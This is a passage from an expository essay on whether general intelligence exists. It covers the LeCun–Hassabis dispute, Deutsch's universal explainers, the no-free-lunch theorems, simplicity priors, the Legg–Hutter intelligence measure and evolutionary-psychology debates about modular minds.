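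The researchers then changed the processors step by step, beginning with improvements that would help many kinds of program, such as letting one instruction work on several numbers at once. These cut the energy used to about a tenth, which was still some 50 times what the special circuit used. To bring that down to no more than three times, they had to make the processors less general by adding storage and instructions designed for particular parts of the video task, so that one instruction could set off hundreds of sums.

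This is good evidence for Kelly's maxim about trade-offs, but the factor of 500 doesn't apply to every task. Hameed and colleagues chose video compression partly because special circuits were known to have a large advantage there. The advantage should be smaller where each operation does more work, because the overhead is then a smaller share of the total. The figure also measures energy and chip area, so it doesn't mean that the general-purpose system did the job 500 times worse.

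General-purpose chips spread partly because, as Hameed and colleagues note, processors share the cost of design across many uses. If a chip costs 50 million dollars to design and the maker sells 100 million of them, the design adds 50 cents to the cost of each. If the chip suits only one product that sells 10,000 units, the design adds 5,000 dollars to each. A buyer will often accept wasted electricity to avoid that cost, especially for a washing machine, which needs little computing.

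Programs are also much easier to change than circuits. A company that discovers a mistake, or thinks of a new use, can send its customers new software for chips they already own. This makes a general-purpose chip most useful to people who don't yet know what they will need it to do.

Special-purpose circuits have survived where a job is demanding and common enough to justify them. A phone can have a general-purpose processor for its many apps and a dedicated circuit for video. Neither kind has permanently displaced the other in the market, and the best design depends on how often each job comes up and how much it costs to be ready for all of them.

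### LeCun and Hassabis on brains and chess

The dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025 centred on the difference between what a machine could do in principle and what it can do in the time available. LeCun had argued on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck, that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he described as highly specialized. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, as The Decoder reported.

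Hassabis, who thought LeCun was really attacking universal intelligence, replied on the social network X that brains are "extremely general". He accepted one lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he said generality is about what a system could learn in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense". He called the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) "approximate Turing Machines".

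Hassabis's comparison conflates carrying out a program with learning one. People can clearly do the first, given enough paper. Church wrote in a 1937 review, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions can count as a kind of Turing machine. But someone who learns a skill from experience has to find the program, and Turing's result does not guarantee that a universal machine will find the right one.

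A learner could try every possible program in turn until one fitted the data. With unlimited time this might work for a great many tasks, which supports Hassabis's position in theory. In practice, Pinker's objection to blind search applies, so a successful learner must have some way of trying the promising programs first. To find out how far human shortcuts extend beyond the problems our ancestors faced, we would have to study brains, because we cannot work it out from the theory of computation.

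LeCun said "we suck" at chess because people lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he added that if people really had general intelligence, nobody could buy a 30-dollar gadget that beats them at chess. He also drew on Moravec's paradox, that computers easily do some things people find hard, such as calculus, but struggle with things any cat can do. If our sense of what is difficult reflects what evolution prepared us for, the ease with which we handle everyday life does not prove that our intelligence is general.

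Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, may not play perfectly, since his memory and his time for each move are limited. But Hassabis thought it incredible that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well.

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Ordinary programmers can now write software that plays much better, so in their view he is "not objectively good at chess". They take him as the best case of human adaptation and conclude that people cannot adapt well to tasks outside the range that evolution favoured. They add that many animals have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation (navigating by echoes).

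Chess settles less of the disagreement than either side suggests. LeCun attributes our weakness at chess to our lack of speed and memory, but Hassabis assumes an unlimited supply of both. Suppose a computer examines a million positions before it moves. A person who spent one minute on each could make the same move after nearly two years of continuous work. A chess computer that beats us is therefore consistent with both Hassabis's claim about what we could do in principle and LeCun's claim that we cannot do it in a real game.

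The invention of chess is weak evidence in the other direction. People invented the game to suit themselves, so it was likely to be one they could learn and enjoy. The 747 is a better example, since people did not choose the laws of flight. But thousands of people designed and built it with the help of earlier discoveries, so it may be better evidence of what people can do together than of the range of any one brain.

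Goldfeder and colleagues also say that it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able in principle to carry out any computation. They argue that it would not matter if brains were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

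People can master only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, and each way of assigning answers to them is a different task. For almost all these tasks, the answers follow no pattern, so a system could master one only by storing a separate answer for every combination. No brain or computer has nearly enough memory for that. Since this limit applies equally to every physical system, it is no special reason to call people narrow. It is a good reason not to promise universal intelligence, but Hassabis could still say that people are general over the patterned problems that the world actually contains.

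LeCun's forecast also shows that they disagree less than their language suggests. He told Manyika there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, though he denies that this range of intelligence should be called "general".

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch makes a stronger claim for people than Hassabis does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that human beings are "universal explainers". For Deutsch, an explanation is an account of what exists, how it works and why. For example, the tilt of the earth's axis explains the seasons, while a calendar only predicts them. He thinks any being that can create new explanations as people do could in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

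On this view, generality is a threshold, and there is no higher level of generality beyond it. Deutsch compares it with systems for writing numbers. Tallies and Roman numerals become unwieldy or need new symbols as numbers get bigger, but with the digits 0 to 9 and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, one can write any whole number. Adding two more digits would make some numbers shorter to write but would not allow any new ones. Computers passed a similar threshold when they became universal. A newer computer may be faster and have more memory, but it can perform only the same set of computations.

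Deutsch concludes that no alien or machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond cats. It might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference by using computers. He also thinks that believing otherwise amounts to believing in the supernatural. If part of the world were forever beyond human explanation, we could only accept that it happens, as people once accepted the will of the gods.

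Every phone is a universal computer, but a phone without a suitable program cannot explain anything. Deutsch accepts this, and thinks explaining depends on a kind of program that nobody yet knows how to write. That means he cannot rely on Turing's proof that one machine can imitate all the others. Turing could prove this because he had defined exactly what each machine could do. Nobody has defined explanation as exactly, so the claim that people can explain everything explicable is a conjecture.

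Others think that human understanding may have natural limits. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that our minds may be unable to grasp the solutions to some problems, including how the brain produces consciousness, just as a rat's mind cannot grasp some ideas that a person can. Such a limit need be no more supernatural than our inability to hear a dog whistle. Deutsch would answer that rats are below the threshold because they do not create explanations at all, so their limits are not evidence about beings above it.

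Echolocation gives him some support. People cannot navigate in the dark as bats do, but they have worked out how bats do it and have built sonar. Lacking the natural ability did not stop them from explaining it. But if there are things that we could never understand, we may not even be able to ask the right questions about them, so successes like this one cannot rule them out, however many there are.

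Time is a problem for Deutsch, as it was for Hassabis. Suppose a machine found an explanation ten million pages long. Someone who read a page a minute for eight hours every day would need 57 years to finish it, without stopping to think. A computer could search the pages or check the calculations, but that would not make the reader understand them. Perhaps a good explanation can always be made shorter, but Deutsch would have to show that. Otherwise one universal explainer could understand in an afternoon what another would not live long enough to learn.

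## Does mathematics rule out a learner that is good at everything?

A universal computer can run any program, but a learner has to find a program that fits the world, usually from little evidence. In the 1990s the researcher David Wolpert proved that all learners do equally well on average across every problem they could face. He and a colleague proved a similar result for searching through options. These results are called the no-free-lunch theorems, and LeCun and Hassabis both refer to them in their exchange.

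### Three kinds of mushroom

Suppose an island has three kinds of mushroom, and each kind is either safe (0) or poisonous (1). A function labels each kind 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. For example, the function 001 labels the first two kinds safe and the third poisonous.

A learner sees the labels of the first two kinds and must predict the third. If the two labels agree, it predicts the same label. If they differ, it predicts 0.

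| Labels seen | Prediction | Right if the function is | Wrong if the function is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 111 | 110 |

Whatever the learner sees, two functions remain possible, and they differ on the third mushroom. Any prediction therefore fits exactly one of the two functions in each row. If all eight functions are equally likely, the rule is right half the time, and so is every other rule, even a perverse one that predicts a change after two matching labels.

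Now suppose that mushrooms on the island tend to be alike. The functions 000 and 111 have a probability of 0.3 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.4 equally, about 0.067 each. The learner's rule is right for both of the likely functions and two of the unlikely ones, so it succeeds about 73 percent of the time (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.067 + 0.067). No rule can do better on this island, and a learner that always made the opposite prediction would be right about 27 percent of the time.

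The rule works now because it assumes that things which have been alike so far will stay alike, and on the island they do. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. A learner without one that fits its environment can do no better than guess.

### The theorems and their conditions

Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely stated, for any two learning algorithms A and B, there are "as many" functions on which A can expect fewer errors as functions on which B can. The proof gives all functions equal weight, treats every wrong answer as equally bad, and counts only errors on cases outside the training data. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* adds that the labels must be free of noise. The condition about training data matters because a learner that remembered its examples would otherwise beat one that forgot them.

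One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Averaged over all possible functions, keeping the method that makes the most errors would work just as well. In a later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he traces the underlying worry to David Hume, who asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past.

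Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the corresponding theorem for search, where the aim is to find the best of a finite number of options. A chemist looking for the most effective mixture of drugs, for instance, can test one mixture at a time and use the results so far to choose the next. Let *f* be the function that gives each option its value, *a* a search method, and *d* a list of the values found in *m* tests. Then for any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂:

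Σ_*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

P is the probability that the method finds exactly that list of values, and Σ_*f* is the sum over all possible functions. The totals are equal for every list, so the two methods have the same average success under any way of scoring the lists.

It follows that someone looking for the highest point in a landscape does no better by walking uphill than by walking downhill, on average over all possible landscapes. Most of these landscapes have completely jumbled heights, so a slope gives no clue to what lies beyond it. The theorem compares methods only by how many new options they test, not by computing time, so one method could still run much faster than another.

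When two methods have the same average score, one can still win by larger margins than the other. Suppose method A scores 3, 1 and 2 on three problems, and method B scores 1, 2 and 3. Both total 6, but A beats B by 2 points on the first problem, while B never beats A by more than 1. Wolpert and Macready show that such asymmetries can occur, and Wolpert later speculated that they might explain why people prefer cross-validation to its opposite.

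### From the theorems to "no general intelligence"

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They argue that no single algorithm works best for every problem, so nobody could build such a system. This is a good objection to definitions that require a system to be best at everything. But the theorems give specialists no advantage either. Averaged over all functions, a program that answers 0 to every question does as well as the most gifted scientist. If generality meant doing well in that average, people would count as neither general nor specialized, because they would score the same as random guessing.

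Real problems are not drawn uniformly from all functions, and Wolpert and Macready say this is "certainly true" of the problems practitioners face. Wolpert has since written that the no-free-lunch theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating a uniform distribution, which he used as a tool for proving things about other distributions.

All search methods tie exactly only under very special conditions. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider sets in which every function is equally likely. All search methods tie on such a set only if it is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's values among the options always produces a function in the set. The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, because moving the 1 never leads outside it, but {001, 010} is not. With three options and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are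 closed. With four options, only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint conclude that closed sets are a negligible share of the total and that practical problems are unlikely to form one.

But structure in the world doesn't help a learner whose assumptions about it are wrong. If 001 and 110 were the likely functions on the island, with a probability of 0.3 each, the rule that was right 73 percent of the time would be right only 27 percent of the time. Wolpert and Macready also averaged over all the ways a world could be non-uniform, and again found that every method did equally well. So knowing only that the world has structure gives a researcher no reason to prefer one method to another. The researcher needs to know what the structure is and choose a method that fits it.

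This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify a learner before knowing anything about the world. It is a smaller problem for general intelligence, because a learner whose assumptions fit the world will succeed whether or not anyone can justify them. Natural selection could have given people useful assumptions by eliminating animals that had worse ones.

The sceptic's conclusion follows from the theorems only if real problems call for conflicting assumptions, so that whatever helps a learner recognize faces hinders it in learning grammar or physics. That may be true, but the theorems are no evidence for it, since they would also hold in a world where all problems called for the same assumptions.

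Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, whereas a specialist can use it all on a few. This argument is separate from the theorems, which don't involve energy, and it assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who learns to add in columns can add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without having divided her effort among them. Other tasks may have much less in common, and training a network on one can even make it worse at another, so the effect of breadth on performance has to be measured.

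### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

The assumption that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones might fit many problems at once. Mathematicians define "simple" precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

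Most possible strings, like the coin tosses, have no pattern. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that learning fails under a uniform draw because the draw nearly always produces a function with no pattern to learn. They prove that if the labels are random and there are enough of them, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing. But they hold that real data are full of simple patterns, and that neural networks have a built-in preference for them.

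To test how far the preference for simple rules extends, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a picture, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a vision network on these pictures. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but there was no reason for them to be related here. The network still learned to classify new rows well, and the researchers attribute almost all of this success to its preference for simple rules.

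They also gave GPT-3 number sequences, some of which came from short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as *i* rises from 0 to 3. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than the small versions did. Even untrained versions of the older GPT-2, whose settings were random, produced simple strings of 0s and 1s much more often than coin tosses would.

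A general learner could also contain many specialized ones and choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if someone used 20,000 held-back examples to pick the best of 100 million models, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that the winner's error rate on new data was within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. They also blended a small vision network, which did well when examples were scarce, with a large one that did well when they were plentiful. With a penalty for relying on the large network, the blend worked well in both situations.

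These results are good evidence that one learner can handle very different problems, but not that it would handle each as well as a specialist. A vision network that works on airline data could still do worse than a method designed for tables. Researchers had also assembled these data sets to predict something, so they probably chose subjects with patterns to find.

Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge limits. Transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down. A preference for simple rules does not help with these algorithms, because the network cannot run them.

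Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which assumptions to build into a learner. Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument from simplicity, saying that it "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" (a prior is the probabilities one starts with). Some algorithms do better under this assumption, which is consistent with his theorems. Both sides can be right, because Wolpert proved that a preference for simplicity is an assumption, and the experiments suggest that it is a good one for many problems people care about.

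Simplicity helps less with search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) gave each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the probability. With these weights, some search methods beat others once there are enough options, but the average number of tests every method needs to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options.

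Some functions are easy to describe but hard to search. For example, a lock with 1,000 settings that opens only at number 417 has a short description, but each failed attempt rules out only that setting, so finding the right one takes about 500 attempts on average. Everitt and colleagues call such functions needles in a haystack. They consider their limit mainly of theoretical importance, because it still allows some methods to be vastly faster than others. A specialist would also find the lock no easier to open without extra information, such as the sound of the mechanism.

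A pattern can help with prediction without helping with search. On the island where mushrooms tend to be alike, someone predicting the third kind can be right 73 percent of the time, but someone looking for a poisonous mushroom gains nothing by choosing carefully which kind to test next. This is because all functions with the same number of poisonous kinds are still equally likely there, and Igel and Toussaint proved that search methods perform equally well on average under exactly that condition.

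### Counting the functions a mind can hold

Goldfeder and colleagues argue by counting, without using averages, that people can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. The number of possible functions does grow extremely fast. If a task is to answer yes or no based on *n* yes-or-no facts, there are 2^*n* combinations of facts and 2^(2^*n*) ways to assign answers to those combinations. Three facts allow 256 functions, five allow more than 4 billion, and for ten the number of functions has 309 digits.

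A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, so it can represent at most 2^B different functions. To hold any yes-or-no function of *n* yes-or-no facts, it needs 2^*n* bits. A one-terabyte disk has 8 trillion bits, which is enough for any function of 42 facts but not of 43. A black-and-white picture of 7 by 7 pixels contains 49 such facts, so storing an arbitrary way of sorting these pictures into two classes would take about 70 terabytes, far more than the disk holds.

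Yet people easily sort much larger pictures by whether they show a cat, because the sorting follows patterns. Almost none of the missing functions have any. Goldblum and colleagues give a standard bound showing that at most one string in 512 has a program that is 10 or more bits shorter than the string itself. To set someone a patternless task, you would have to give them the whole list of answers, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, a library owns only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible 300-page books, but this doesn't matter to readers because nearly all the others consist of random letters.

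Some of the missing functions could still matter. People need a few lists without much pattern, such as everyone's telephone number, but they can write these down. More worryingly, some useful functions may have patterns that are too complicated for us or of a kind we never notice. These are presumably the blind spots Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind. Counting cannot show how many there are, because even billions would be a vanishingly small share of all functions, just as the functions we can represent are.

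### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter built a preference for simplicity into their formula for universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate, and Σ_μ means summing over all of them. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment over time, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

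Suppose there were only three environments, a maze, a card game and a market, and their shortest programs had 1, 2 and 3 bits. (Real programs are much longer.) Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in each of the others would score 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525. An agent that earned 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in each of the others would score 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The first agent would count as slightly more intelligent, although the second did better in two of the three environments.

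Because the weights are unequal, agents don't all tie as they do in the no-free-lunch theorems. The weights also partly address an objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the definition as unfeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments. The formula doesn't require that, because an environment whose shortest program has 100 bits can add at most 2^(−100) to the score, and a finite, though possibly enormous, number of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. Their objection is a reason not to make a top score the goal, but the formula can still compare agents that fall far short of one. A more practical problem is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score.

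The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an ideal agent that gives environments the same weights as the measure does and always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it exactly.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To apply the formula, one has to pick a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs will be measured, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that on another machine the maze took 3 bits and the market only 1. The maze expert's score would drop to about 0.26, and the other agent's would rise to 0.65.

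The choice of machine makes only a limited difference when describing data. A translation program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant. The same is true of the number of errors that an ideal simplicity-based predictor makes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no similar bound holds for agents that act.

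Leike and Hutter described a machine that gives one environment an enormous weight. This environment is normal as long as the agent follows a certain policy, which could be as silly as always turning left. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it enters what Leike and Hutter call hell, where its reward is zero forever. A version of AIXI that uses these weights will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. As long as it follows the policy, it never learns whether departing would really end its rewards, because its experiences are the same either way. So an agent that is perfectly rational by its own weights can behave almost exactly like one that always turns left.

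As a result, a suitable choice of machine can bring the score of any computable policy as close as one likes to the maximum, or that of an AIXI using a different machine's weights as close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter, one of whom helped devise the measure, therefore call it "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and hardly anyone would choose one on which eternal punishment for turning right counts as simpler than a maze. A defender of the measure could insist on a natural machine, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural, and Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a partial remedy, a "symmetric" set of weights under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2, but this does not determine how other agents rank.

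Dhar and colleagues let the evaluator choose the weights instead of searching for natural ones. They define a system's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks (a list of tasks with a probability for each). Anyone who disagrees with the ranking can then see which tasks it depends on. A hospital and a games company would list different tasks and might rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

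## Is the human mind one general-purpose mechanism or many special ones?

A learner does better than guessing only if its assumptions fit its environment. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, think people inherit many separate sets of assumptions, each suited to one kind of problem. Some argue that a mind with only general methods of learning and reasoning could never have evolved.

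In a passage that Wheeler and Atkinson quote in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, the anthropologist Donald Symons argues that there can be no general problem solver because there is "no such thing as a general problem". Animals face only specific problems, such as finding water, escaping from a leopard or recognizing their own young. Symons compares a general problem solver to a kitchen device that could grill, freeze and chop, or a single organ that could pump blood and digest meals.

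Symons is right about that, but it doesn't follow that each problem needs its own solver. One stomach digests bread, meat and fruit, even though nobody eats food in general. Wheeler and Atkinson, a philosopher and a psychologist, advise defenders of general mechanisms to concede that a universal problem solver makes no sense. The defenders can still believe in a mechanism that works in many domains. Generality is then a matter of degree, as it is with machines. A desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus.

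### Massive modularity

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby made the fullest case against a general-purpose mind, and *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) gives its main steps. They start from adaptive problems, such as finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding predators. An adaptive problem is one that our ancestors faced repeatedly and whose solution helped them or their relatives reproduce. A domain is one such problem or a group of related ones. A domain-specific mechanism deals with a single domain, while a domain-general mechanism applies the same procedure in many.

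Psychologists often call a domain-specific mechanism a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to popularize the word, thought that modules handle perception and language but not reasoning. Cosmides and Tooby think that modules handle reasoning too, and that people have hundreds or thousands of them. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) uses "massive modularity" for the view that innate modules make up most or all of the mind.

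In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby extend the comparison with tools to the body, which has a separate heart and liver for the same reason that people own both screwdrivers and saws: different problems need different tools. They apply this reasoning to the mind as well, since the standards a woman uses to choose food could lead her to choose a mate badly.

Their example from nature is the vervet monkey, which has a different alarm call for each of its main predators. Vervets climb a tree when they hear the leopard call. The eagle call makes them look up or dive into the bushes, and the snake call makes them stand on their hind legs and search the grass. If they had only one all-purpose alarm, they would not know which response to make.

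The monkeys might not need a separate mechanism for each of the three responses they need to make. People react differently to shouts of "Snake!" and "Fire!", but they understand both because they know one language. Efficiency arguments also show at most that a specialized mechanism would have been better, and Samuels points out that evolution does not always produce the best design.

### Could a purely general mind have survived?

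Cosmides and Tooby therefore go further and claim that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms would have failed at tasks that our ancestors had to perform to survive and reproduce.

Cosmides and Tooby argue first that success means different things in different domains. Someone who learns by trial and error has to be able to recognize an error. Suppose a general learner discovered that sex produces children and decided to have it at every opportunity. It would sometimes mate with close relatives, which tends to harm the offspring. If it then learned to avoid sex with relatives, it might generalize and avoid them altogether, but failing to help relatives also reduces its evolutionary success. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people need at least as many mechanisms as there are incompatible standards of success. Their argument doesn't establish this, because a learner that needs several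 standards could still apply one method of learning to all of them, just as one teacher can mark both spelling and sums.

Their next argument is that nobody lives long enough to observe some of the consequences that matter. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread if it follows this rule:

*C* < *r* × *B*

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping a relative when *C* < *rB*, where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both measured by their effect on reproduction, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a full brother or sister, *r* is 1/2. Suppose a woman can give her brother a benefit of 3 at a cost to herself of 2. By Hamilton's rule she should refuse, because 2 is more than half of 3. But her mother is equally related to both children, so she gains if the daughter helps, since 3 is more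 than 2. Her brother also gains, because he receives the full benefit and bears only half of her cost. Her family will therefore urge her to help, and she can't tell from anything she sees that the advice is bad for the spread of her own genes. Natural selection can still produce the right tendency, since people who have it leave more copies of their genes over many generations. This is a good reason to think that people inherit some guidance about particular domains, whatever form it takes.

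The remaining argument is about combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as choices combine. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. A mind that checked a million plans a second would need nearly three hours to check all the ten-step plans and about 32 years to check all the fifteen-step plans.

Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, give the example of a mother whose baby is born with a defect. She ate thousands of substances during her pregnancy, and an open mind would have to consider each one as a possible cause, along with every injury, every curse and the water buffalo she once saw. Ermer et al. think natural selection dealt with this problem through the nausea and food aversions of early pregnancy, which keep women away from many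 foods that could harm an embryo, even if nobody knows the foods are dangerous.

A related difficulty, which AI researchers call the frame problem, is working out which beliefs a new piece of information affects. If you hear that a bridge has closed, you should change your beliefs about your journey to work but not about the boiling point of water. Checking every belief would take too long. Rules for picking out the relevant beliefs would help, but you would then need to know which rule was relevant. It is also hard to see how anyone could judge whether a belief is relevant before retrieving it from memory.

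A module can avoid the frame problem if it can access only a small stock of information, a restriction psychologists call encapsulation. Wheeler and Atkinson reply that a general procedure's access can be restricted too. An early robot, Shakey, moved blocks between rooms using general-purpose logic and built-in knowledge of its simple surroundings. This worked because its designers had decided in advance what would be relevant. Wheeler and Atkinson think such work suggests that general mechanisms with specialized information might be able to solve our ancestors' problems, but they doubt that these mechanisms would have outperformed specialized ones.

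Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 1994 that no AI system of the time could solve our ancestors' everyday problems. Language models have since weakened the argument from combinatorial explosion. One training procedure can give a model usable knowledge of cooking, law and chemistry, and the model can answer questions about any of them without trying every possible answer. But it learns from text in which people have already connected related facts, so its success doesn't show that a blank slate could have survived in our ancestors' environment.

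### Do people have a mechanism for catching cheats?

The best-known experiments in the dispute use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether any card breaks the rule?

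The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 cannot break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. Many choose the A alone, or the A and the 4.

Familiar subjects only sometimes make the puzzle easier. In 1989 Cosmides reported that people do much better when the rule is a social contract, in which anyone who takes a benefit has to meet a requirement. Suppose an office has the rule "If you take a coffee, you must put a pound in the jar." The four cards each stand for a person and read "took a coffee", "took no coffee", "paid" and "didn't pay". Most people see at once that they should check the person who took a coffee and the person who didn't pay. About three-quarters of people solved Cosmides's social-contract problems, even when she invented a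 strange rule, such as that only men with tattooed faces may eat cassava root.

To find out whether people were using logic, Cosmides reversed the rule. In the office, it would become "If you put a pound in the jar, you get a coffee." Logically, this rule fails if someone pays and gets no coffee, so the cards to check are "paid" and "took no coffee". But a person looking for cheats would still check "took a coffee" and "didn't pay". Wheeler and Atkinson report that people overwhelmingly look for the cheats in such problems, although this is logically wrong. Cosmides inferred that people have a mechanism specialized for reasoning about social exchange. The result counts against the idea that a familiar setting merely helps people apply ordinary logic, but Wheeler and Atkinson caution that people could be following some other general rule.

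Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people draw whatever conclusions from a rule come to mind most easily, and stop when these seem relevant enough. The rule about vowels makes people think of vowels and even numbers, so they choose the A and perhaps the 4. The rule about coffee makes them think of someone who drinks without paying, so they choose the right cards. If this is correct, people should also do well on problems that have nothing to do with cheating, as long as the story draws attention to the combination that would break the rule.

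Sperber and his colleagues wrote problems of this kind, and most people solved them. One story raised the possibility of virgin mothers, and people had to check the claim that any woman with a child had had sex. Relevance can also explain the answers to the reversed rule, because people know what a coffee jar is for, however the notice is worded. So the card puzzles are weak evidence for a cheat-detecting module, though people might still have one. Sperber objected to the evidence, but he himself thinks the mind is massively modular.

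### Fodor's objection and Samuels's library

Fodor accepted modules for perception but thought reasoning could not work the same way, because people can use anything they know to decide what to believe. Someone who wonders why a neighbour's post is piling up may think of a rail strike, a sick sister or a holiday brochure on the kitchen table. How well a belief is supported also depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes. If reasoning consisted of encapsulated modules, it could not use most of this knowledge.

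Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists agree that the frame problem is very hard. The evolutionary psychologists infer that reasoning must be divided among specialized mechanisms. Fodor thinks that it plainly isn't, and that this is why cognitive scientists understand reasoning so much less well than perception. Samuels points out that evolutionary psychologists do not require their modules to be encapsulated. This protects their view from Fodor's objection, but a module that could use everything a person knows would face the frame problem again.

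Samuels offers an alternative he calls the Library Model, in which people inherit specialized bodies of knowledge, like books on different subjects, but reason about all of them with the same general mechanisms. This would answer each of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments. The library could contain the standards of success for different domains, so nobody would have to learn them. It could also contain something like Hamilton's rule, which nobody could learn in one lifetime, and facts that rule out most possibilities before a search begins.

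In a 1992 chapter that Samuels quotes, Tooby and Cosmides say that a perfectly general system could know only what is true in every conceivable universe. Samuels agrees that such a system would be hopeless. But a mechanism that is general because it works on many subjects can still have knowledge about them. Cosmides and Tooby come close to allowing this. They say that general mechanisms could have evolved if they were surrounded by specialized ones, and they count a mechanism as specialized if it either follows special procedures or works on special information.

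The two models are hard to tell apart by experiment. In one common test, a child sees Sally put a marble in one place and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds answer correctly. In the studies that Samuels discusses, autistic adolescents and adults had considerable difficulty with such questions, even when they had normal IQs. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes numbers and spatial tasks very hard, usually answered correctly.

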